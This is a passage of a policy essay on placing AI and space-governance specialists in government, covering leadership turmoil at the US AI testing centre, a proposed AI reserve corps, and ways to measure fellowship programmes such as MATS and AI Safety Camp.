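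Four months later the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." By autumn 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match Trump's preferred name for AI.

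The centre's work changed less than the names suggest. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that early in Trump's term the centre worked informally with OpenAI and Anthropic, testing whether their models could hack computers or help somebody build a biological or nuclear weapon. A specialist who joined in 2024 to look for dangerous abilities in AI models and kept the job could have gone on doing much the same work. This is a point in favour of teaching people a practical skill, since a new administration is more likely to have a use for it than for a position on AI safety.

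### Four days in April

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct the centre. He had done research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he knew how the most advanced models worked. But Anthropic was in a legal fight with the administration after refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had declared the company a supply chain risk.

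Burns was out within days, and accounts of how it happened differ. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relays the Washington Post's anonymous sources, who said he started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday because he had worked at Anthropic. One of them said some senior White House figures had not known of his selection in advance. MeriTalk, a trade news site that also relied on the Post, wrote that the White House had only then realised where he used to work.

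The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, gave a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department chose someone else while Burns was still completing the paperwork and introductions for his new job. An official thanked him and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The site first wrote that he would leave the centre, but later withdrew that wording.

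The Post's version is easier to believe, because the department gave no reason for dropping a man it had just chosen and would have had an interest in presenting a White House order as its own change of plan. Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, was certain that Anthropic was the reason. He wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job, and called his removal "a dumb but predictable own goal".

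Rick Bright lost the leadership of his agency in 2020 after months of disagreement with his superiors, but Burns lost his post before he had time to disagree with anyone. This is a problem for a programme that wants to place first-rate technical people, since many of them will have worked at one of a few AI companies, any of which may fall out with a president. A funder can reduce the risk by making sure the right officials hear about an appointment before it becomes public, as a good political adviser could have told Burns's sponsors.

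His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*) that the appointment had always been temporary, though the department had not said so when it announced him. The department expected to name a new director within weeks. In early November the centre still had only an acting director, Arvind Raman, who also runs NIST.

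### Who hears the results

Testers who kept their jobs at the centre could not be sure that anyone would hear their findings. In June 2026 officials told the centre to stop publishing reports on its reviews of AI models while they implemented Trump's new testing order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a scheme to coordinate reports of security flaws across agencies, and NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, noted that the centre was not among the participants. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

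Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration then planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House in October. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited those two to help manage the centre six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the job. A White House official blamed the planned move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

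In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports this, along with critics' fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump might bring the centre more attention and money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

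On Dafoe's theory this should be good news, because people who understand the models now work beside those who make the decisions. Private advice can have more effect than a published report, as the NSA's request about encryption showed. But publishing lets testers reach people their superiors don't control. Without it, they have to hope their superiors want to hear bad news. A young specialist offered a job there should ask who receives the results and whether anyone else will see them.

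### Losing the post and losing the person

A specialist who leaves the government does not necessarily leave the field. The testing centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, went to Anthropic. Her colleague Paul Christiano may now have more influence as a member of OpenAI's board than he had in the Commerce Department.

Chief AI officers are the closest thing to a larger sample. Biden's 2023 order required every major agency to appoint one to coordinate its use of AI and manage the risks, and the Trump administration kept the post, as GovCIO's *Who’s in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* explains. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, published in October 2026, followed 27 people who had left the job and found that the job had mostly reinforced their existing careers.

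Travis Hoppe, for example, left government after 15 years but kept working on AI. He worked on data and AI at federal health agencies and became the first chief AI officer of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He then took the same title at a company called GroundVue, according to GovCIO's *A Former CDC AI Chief’s Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government*.

The study is reassuring about whether people stay in the field, but less so about what a placement achieves. If somebody would have worked on AI anyway, a funder who helped them into government can claim credit for their work there but for little of what they did afterward. Chief AI officers are usually well into their careers, though, and a placement may do more to change the career of a 28-year-old, as the NIH training programme seems to have done for young doctors. Most chief AI officers also spend their time on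 how an agency uses AI, which is some way from post-AGI problems.

Many other former officials have gone to the AI industry. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, has counted more than 100 senior Biden administration staff who now work for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. It publishes the list as a warning, because it expects these people to hold power again under a future Democratic president. A field-builder might instead see people who could return to government knowing much more about AI. Both would need to know what jobs these people do, because a former official who lobbies for Meta learns different things from one who tests its models.

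New York and some other states advertised for federal workers who had lost their jobs in 2025, but no public record shows how many AI specialists took up such offers or how many left public service. Some people returned to federal agencies, but GAO could not work out how many because the agencies' data did not distinguish rehired employees from new ones.

The political appointees are easier to track. Fall returned to government in 2026 after nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. David Sacks was a special government employee, limited to 130 days of service. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that when those days ran out in March 2026, he became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. His objections still helped to delay Trump's testing order in May. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, planned to leave in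 June. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) named Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as the person continuing their work.

Sacks kept his influence because the president still wanted his advice, and Fall could return because his party had returned to power. Kelly and Christiano will probably have to wait until at least 2029 for a comparable government post, and a specialist who waits four or eight years for a friendly president could miss the intelligence explosion. A funder could therefore do a lot of good cheaply by paying recently dismissed specialists for six months while they look for another public job in a state, in Congress or abroad, so that companies don't hire them first.

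### A reserve instead of a post

If specialists can't count on keeping government jobs, the government could borrow them when it needs them. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, published by the Institute for Law & AI in November 2025, proposes a national AI reserve corps of experts from companies, universities and nonprofits who would get security clearances and train together in advance. The government could call them up within days to serve briefly as special government employees, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists.

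One argument for a reserve is cost. The testing centre's whole budget, with nothing left for computers, would pay for 50 people at $200,000 each, but only ten at the roughly $1 million that some companies offer new safety researchers. LawAI also argues that the people who know most about the newest models work where companies build them, so specialists' knowledge slowly goes out of date if they spend five years in a ministry, but not if they stay at a company as reservists.

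Existing law makes it hard to borrow people quickly. LawAI examined three of the more promising hiring routes and found that even these usually take three to six months:

- Agencies can borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and share the cost of their salaries, but only from universities, nonprofits and other governments, which rules out the AI companies.
- Agencies can appoint an expert or consultant from a company, but that person may not do work that regular employees already do.
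- Schedule A, a set of exceptions to normal hiring rules, lets people do a wider range of work, but their employer can't share the cost.

Security clearances take even longer. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and access to the most sensitive material can take six months to more than a year. Only US citizens can get a clearance, which excludes many of the AI experts who live in America, and the rules on past drug use may put off others. Clearing people before a crisis would avoid the delay but wouldn't help non-citizens.

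Conflicts of interest may be the hardest obstacle to remove. Many of the best candidates own shares or options in the companies whose models they would be judging. Burns apparently gave up valuable stock for a permanent job, but few people would do so for six weeks of service, and conflict-of-interest rules can also restrict what they do afterward. Relaxing the rules would make it easier to fill a reserve, but its advice would be harder to trust. Candidates' employers might also refuse to release them, since a company whose model has just caused a disaster will need its own experts. LawAI recommends paying other organisations to keep experts on call, which would avoid some of the hiring problems.

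Political decisions could also undermine a reserve. Trump could cancel a list of experts that existed only by executive order as easily as he cancelled the Talent Surge's mandate. A law would protect it better, but the White House could still decline to call up anyone who had worked at a company it disliked.

LawAI designed the reserve for emergencies such as the theft of an AI model or a cyberattack that uses one. In those cases officials know that something has gone wrong and mainly need somebody who understands it. Even a reserve that included someone as qualified as Carter Mecher might not have helped in February 2020, because the officials in charge did not yet agree that there was an emergency. Somebody has to decide to call up a reserve before it can act, so it can supplement permanent staff who notice problems early but can't replace them.

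If a similar reserve covered space law, Ruth could take the satellite company's offer in 2027, get her clearance ahead of time and be in Washington within a day when the crisis came in 2031. But by then she would own shares in a firm that might profit from exclusive claims on the Moon, and she would have to sell them or stay out of the decision she had trained for.

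## How can the impact of positioning people be measured?

Training programmes mostly measure success by the jobs their trainees get. If Ruth had to sit out the Moon decision because of her shares, the fellowship that trained her would still count her as a success, because she would have a good job in space law and a security clearance.

### What programmes report

MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with research mentors, publishes more figures than most programs. In its call for summer 2026 applications, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni work directly on AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded safety startups. In its autumn call, MATS specified that both figures cover people who finished before 2025. This cutoff is reasonable because newer alumni have had little time to find jobs.

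Survey results can depend heavily on who answers. In an earlier MATS survey, from 2024, 78% of the alumni who replied were doing alignment research, but only 46% replied. If none of the others were doing such research, the true share was about 36%. MATS said it would look up where the others worked, so its later figure of 80% is probably more reliable. By Segerie's count, about 37% of people who attended ML4Good training camps work in the field. MATS therefore looks about twice as successful as ML4Good if the alumni who didn't reply in 2024 were like those who did, and no better if none of them were doing alignment research.

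Founders Pledge reports that all of Horizon's earliest fellows got placements, and that all who finished stayed in policy or public service. It also interviewed several fellows, who all felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. Fellows know their own plans best, but gratitude may bias their answers. Founders Pledge does not mention interviewing rejected applicants, who could have described how easy it was to get into government without Horizon's help.

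Some evaluators also estimate a cost per career change. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a research project for a few weeks. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned, estimates that the camp spends $12,000 to $30,000 for each researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field. This estimate depends heavily on the counting method. The last column below assumes the camp's proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year and 100 participants.

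| Who counts as a new researcher | Share of participants | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who published on AI after the camp but not before | 20.8% | $2,900–$14,400 |
| The same, leaving out people with earlier research experience | 7.9% | $7,600–$38,000 |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 16.7% | $3,600–$18,000 |
| The same, assuming the camp changed nobody who didn't respond | 1.6% | $37,500–$187,500 |

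Arb Research considered 7.9% the most reasonable figure and guessed that the true rate was between 5% and 10%. The last row is deliberately harsh, since only 24 of 249 participants answered the survey. But even the middle rows depend on someone's judgement about whether a particular person would have become a researcher anyway.

The first two rows also count only people who published something. An alumnus who joined a ministry and published nothing would count as a failure on this measure, although the field-building model is supposed to produce people like that.

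### Would they have done it anyway?

None of these figures shows counterfactual impact, because none compares the alumni with similar people who did not take part. This problem grows as programmes become more selective. MATS (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants for about 120 places in summer 2026, and those selected probably had good prospects already. Many are also committed before they arrive. Of the alumni who responded to MATS in 2024, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend.

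Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, thinks the alternatives to the programme were poor. He says many rejected applicants were very proficient and still could not find better options. Without such a programme, a junior researcher might have to win a grant, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. Kidd's account is plausible, though he adds that an independent analysis would be better than an internal one.

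A programme may also speed up a career that would have happened anyway. Asya Bergal's essay on recruitment, *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, quotes someone who would probably have found a way into AI governance regardless, but became useful much faster thanks to a grant and a GovAI fellowship. A gain of two years could be most of what that person contributes if AI matches the best experts by 2030, but it hardly matters if the important decisions come in 2040.

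Several programmes can also claim credit for the same person. Christopher Clay, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked up 647 current and former fellows of nine AI safety and governance fellowships and found that 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. If Ruth does a space governance fellowship in 2026 and a Horizon placement in 2027, both programmes will list her among their successes, and a funder who adds up their reports will count her twice.

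An advantage for the fellow may be worth little to the world. In a 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. The most common answer, from 32 alumni, was better research or technical skills, but a stronger résumé, professional connections and a mentor's reference together received 75 mentions. A better résumé helps someone beat another candidate for a job that the employer would have filled anyway. The impact is the difference between what the fellow and the runner-up would achieve in that job, which could be small or negative. MATS treats the survey results as an upper bound on its impact, since successful alumni were more likely to answer.

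### Starting from the winners

Selection by known successes means choosing cases because they turned out well and then looking for what they have in common. Coefficient Giving's career survey has this problem because it covered people who already worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. The problem is worse in the career stories in Bergal's essay, because she chose people who she thinks are doing high-impact work and asked them how they got there.

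Surveying people in important jobs can make campus groups look effective even if their members were no more likely than other interested students to get those jobs. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 students interested in AI risk join a campus group, and years later 60 of the members and 40 of the others have important jobs. A survey of those 100 people would find that 60% had belonged to a group, even though 1% of members and 1% of non-members got important jobs.

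Coefficient Giving asked people what had influenced them as well as what they had attended, and let them answer without prompting. This makes its survey better than the hypothetical one. But people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done, and nobody surveyed those who attended the same workshops and went into unrelated careers.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Placement figures measure the early steps between training someone and improving a decision. In an example with invented numbers, a programme trains 100 people and all of them learn something useful.

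- 0.6 of them stay in the field, which leaves 60.
- 0.1 of those hold an influential role when the problem arrives, which leaves 6.
- 0.3 of those have expertise that applies to the problem, which leaves 1.8.
- 0.3 of those change the decision.

The expected number of people who change the decision is 100 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.54. If each person's chances are independent of everyone else's, the programme has a 42% chance of changing the decision at least once. At $50,000 a person, the programme costs $5 million, or about $9 million for each person who changes the decision. That could be a bargain, since a good rule about who owns the Moon is surely worth more. But some changes will be for the worse. If one in four is, and each does as much harm as a good change does good, the programme's value falls by half.

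| Change to the programme | People who change the decision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.54 |
| Train 200 people | 1.08 |
| Keep everyone in the field | 0.90 |
| Double the share in influential roles, to 0.2 | 1.08 |
| Double the share with expertise that applies, to 0.6 | 1.08 |
| Double the share who change the decision, to 0.6 | 1.08 |

Doubling any one factor doubles the result, so a funder should find the factor that is cheapest to double. Training 200 people costs about twice as much as training 100. Helping six more of the original 60 into influential posts might cost far less, because it takes introductions and advice more than teaching. Retention, the figure programmes report most proudly, can't double from 0.6, and even perfect retention would increase the result by only two-thirds.

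The calculation is useful for comparing changes like these but gives a very weak estimate of impact. If each of the last three factors could be three times higher or lower, the answer ranges from 0.02 people to nearly 15. A programme at the bottom of that range wastes money and one at the top is extraordinarily effective, yet both could truthfully report that 60% of their alumni are still in the field.

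People also leave influential roles over time. If 20% leave their posts each year, 33% (0.8⁵) are still there after five years, so a programme that places ten people in 2026 should expect about three to be in post in 2031. Placing two people each year from 2026 to 2030 would leave more than five in post in 2031, for the same ten placements. But if the crisis came in 2028, before that year's pair had started, the gradual approach would have about three people in post, while placing everyone in 2026 would have about six. Annual reports that add up every placement a programme has ever made do not show how many people are in post at a given time.

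### Failures that happen together

The 42% figure assumes that people fail independently of one another. Suppose instead that ten recent hires work in the same agency, which has a 20% chance of losing all of them before 2031 and otherwise keeps them all. On average eight will remain. Splitting them evenly between two such agencies keeps the average at eight but reduces the chance of losing everyone to 4%, if the agencies' losses are independent.

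In practice they are related whenever one president controls both, as the dismissals of early 2025 showed, so a second federal agency protects less than the 4% figure suggests.

Clustering also makes a programme harder to evaluate. If thirty fellows join one agency and all keep their jobs for three years, an evaluator has learned mostly that the agency was stable, which is closer to one observation than to thirty.

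A funder might still sensibly put three people in one important office and accept the risk, because one person without allies rarely wins an argument inside an organisation. But the funder should make that choice deliberately, and an average such as 0.54 doesn't show that there is a choice to make.

### Applicants on either side of the line

A fairer test compares the people a programme accepts with similar people it rejects. The nearest thing to a good example is the working paper on the NIH doctors by Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2019). They write that such a test needs capable people who are new to research, a short and intense experience that only some of them get, preferably at random, and many years of records on both groups. They had the records by luck, because someone found old index cards on every doctor interviewed between 1965 and 1975. Most programmes throw away or never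 organise their records of the people they turn down.

Ideally the comparison would cover only people near the selection cut-off, where small accidents decide who gets in. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) made this comparison for junior scientists who applied to the NIH for large research grants between 1990 and 2005. The NIH scores each application and mostly funds those above a cut-off. Scientists just above and just below it looked the same beforehand on every measure, but those just above it typically received about $1.3 million over five years.

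Narrowly missing an NIH grant raised the chance that a scientist would permanently disappear from the NIH system by about 12.6 percentage points. Yet over the next five years, 16.1% of the papers by those who stayed were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the papers by scientists who had narrowly won a grant. Wang and colleagues tested whether this was only because the weaker scientists had given up. They concluded that this explained at most part of the gap, and that the setback itself may have made people better scientists.

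This is a problem for anyone who judges a programme by retention. The near-miss group had about 11% fewer active scientists, but those who remained published as many papers each. Even if everyone who left produced nothing, a rough multiplication gives the near-miss group slightly more highly cited papers per original applicant. Kidd is a single case of the same pattern. According to Bergal's essay, the Future of Humanity Institute rejected him before he joined the pilot of the programme he now helps to run.

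The comparison was really between more and less funding. The rejected scientists received only $270,000 less from the NIH over the first five years, so many of them must have won other grants soon afterward. Citations are also a poor measure of good decisions, and a research grant differs from a training programme.

MATS could run a similar test by comparing applicants just above and just below its admission line. It found that information from the application explained between 8% and 34% of the differences in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort, and that a coding test that helped predict admission did not predict the ratings at all. Many people just below the line would therefore probably have done as well as those just above it, which makes the comparison fair. The about 63 applicants MATS put on a waiting list in summer 2026 are an obvious comparison group.

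The main weakness of comparing participants with rejected applicants is small numbers. If 40% of rejected applicants are in the field three years later, compared with 60% of participants, an evaluator would need about 100 people in each group to detect the difference reliably, or about two cohorts of MATS. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share who reach influential roles would take about 435 people in each group and a wait of five years or more. A space governance fellowship with three scholars is too small for a statistical test to be useful.

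Rejected applicants also apply again, or join another fellowship that teaches much the same things, so they are not an untrained comparison group. Mentors at MATS rank their own applicants, so there are many small cutoffs instead of one. A lottery among borderline applicants would solve the problem of multiple cutoffs. James Evans, a sociologist at a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Measuring the Impacts of Federal Investments in Research* (2011), similarly recommended real experiments because hidden differences between groups can make natural experiments hard to interpret. A lottery would sacrifice little where selectors can barely tell the candidates apart, but directors who trust their own judgement may dislike it.

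Ordinary comparisons with rejected applicants are easier but less convincing, because the winners were presumably stronger candidates already. For example, Bredella, McGroarty and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program*, compared promotions, grants and publications among winners of a two-year Harvard research award and unsuccessful applicants.

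Comparing participants with people of similar backgrounds helps to measure a programme's impact, but it is slow. *Broadening participation* followed undergraduates in two American science training programmes for 20 years. Many more of them completed doctorates than students matched to them on 11 characteristics, though the matching could not rule out unmeasured differences. A programme that started in 2026 would not have results over the same period until 2046.

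A funder can also choose an outcome that makes its own program look successful. The NIH has paid for a prestigious training fellowship since the mid-1970s, but few researchers have evaluated how such awards affect later careers, according to *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*. That study judged success largely by whether fellows later applied for or won NIH grants. An AI safety funder does much the same when it counts alumni working at organisations it also funds.

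### Starting from the decision

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by starting with a decision and working backward. They would choose the decision without knowing whether any trained person took part, then find out who wrote the first draft, who changed it, and whom each of those people had listened to. Agrawala did this for the founding of the IPCC, where relying only on participants' memories would have meant crediting the wrong meetings.

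Secrecy limits this method. Reporters reconstructed the White House accord of September 2026 within weeks, but the NSA's request about encryption stayed hidden for months, and some of its details may never come out. An evaluator will therefore mostly trace public decisions, where outsiders and their papers tend to matter more. Questions that never reach a minister leave no decision to trace, although getting a question to a minister may be the most useful thing a specialist ever does.

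A simpler method is to ask decision-makers, soon after a crisis, whom they called in the first two days. Evaluators should ask for names before mentioning any programme, as Coefficient Giving did in its survey. They would have to ask staff too, because a secretary of state may remember phoning a famous professor but not know that Ruth wrote the page in front of them. Being named doesn't prove influence either, since Anthony Fauci received warnings from the Red Dawn group and paid them little attention.

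Predictions could help answer the hardest question, which is what would have happened otherwise. For example, each January, Ruth and the head of her office could separately write down what position the office will take on ten questions likely to come up that year, and what position it would take without her. Their answers would be partly guesses, and Ruth has a reason to overrate her influence, though her boss has less of one. If both expect the same decisions with or without her, that is fairly good evidence that she is making little difference.

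Predictions about a rare crisis are less useful because the crisis may not come for ten years, or may take a form that nobody predicted. Officials may also refuse to put such judgements in writing. Judging specialists by their effect on routine decisions could mislead too, since someone who changes nothing in a quiet year might be the only person who understands what is happening during a crisis.

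### Keeping the whole list

All these methods work better if a programme fixes its list of alumni at the start and follows everyone on it. Clay's database is a useful start. From a quick estimate by eye, he put about 4.5% of the fellows, around 30 people, at the leading AI companies outside their safety teams, which some critics would count as harm. He says he does not yet know how to deal with the counterfactual question. Public profiles also miss some of the people who matter most, because someone with a secret job at an intelligence agency may not have one.

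Numbers on small groups need particular care. MATS first reported that 7% of its respondents were working to make AI more capable, then corrected this to 1.4%, or one person, after removing people who had not finished the programme in the period or had answered too late. Including the late answers would have made the figure three out of 74, or about 4%.

A good list would also record what people intended to do before the training. At the National Academies workshop, Henry Sauermann, a professor of strategic management, wished for data that followed doctoral students from the day they started, including why they enrolled and how their aims changed. He noted that existing data revealed very little about students who drop out. A fellowship could ask its fellows on the first day what they would be doing if it had turned them down.

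Asking people what they would do without a programme would be more informative when they are deciding whether to join than after a successful career. In 1998 Fauci said that the NIH programme "did not help" his career but "made it", and that without it he would probably have been practising medicine in Manhattan. He may be right, but he was recalling a choice from decades earlier, and by then he was one of the most famous doctors in America.

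Some alumni aren't sure whether a programme's effect was positive or negative. One told MATS that they would probably not have gone into technical research without the programme, and put the chance that this was a good thing at under 70%. Programmes should ask alumni for answers like this and publish them.

### Results that would count against the claim

A single crisis in which no alumnus mattered would be weak evidence against a programme, because on the invented numbers above, a programme that works exactly as planned has a 58% chance of changing nothing. If five such programmes each trained 100 people for a different, unrelated crisis, the chance that none of them changed anything would be about 7%. A funder who saw that result should start to doubt the numbers.

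The clearest evidence against the claim would come from comparing applicants whom programmes narrowly accepted with those they narrowly rejected. If both groups were equally likely to hold influential roles five years later, the training, contacts and reputation gained from admission would have made little difference. If fellows stayed in the field more often but were no more likely to reach these roles, the programmes would be producing researchers, and funders should judge the programmes by those researchers' papers.

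The strong claim that people are most of the value would also fail if written work proved useful without its authors' involvement. Suppose evaluators traced twenty important decisions about AI made between 2026 and 2030. If officials in most of them had used text by authors they had never met, the product model would be closer to the truth. Both models would be in doubt if officials relied mainly on lawyers and old colleagues with no background in AI, and did about as well as officials who could call specialists.

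Funders should write down such results, with numbers and dates, before they see any data. Otherwise they can always explain away a disappointing result by pointing to what the fellows learned.

A funder could test the value of specialist training without waiting for a crisis. It could give twenty teams of officials the same AI system and the same simulated dispute over the lunar south pole, and put a trained space specialist on ten of the teams. Experienced diplomats would then grade each team's advice without knowing which teams had a specialist. With twenty teams, the test could detect only a large difference, and a simulation can't show whom a president would trust. But if the diplomats rated the teams with specialists no higher, the funder would have good reason to stop paying for months of study and spend the money on getting capable people into office.
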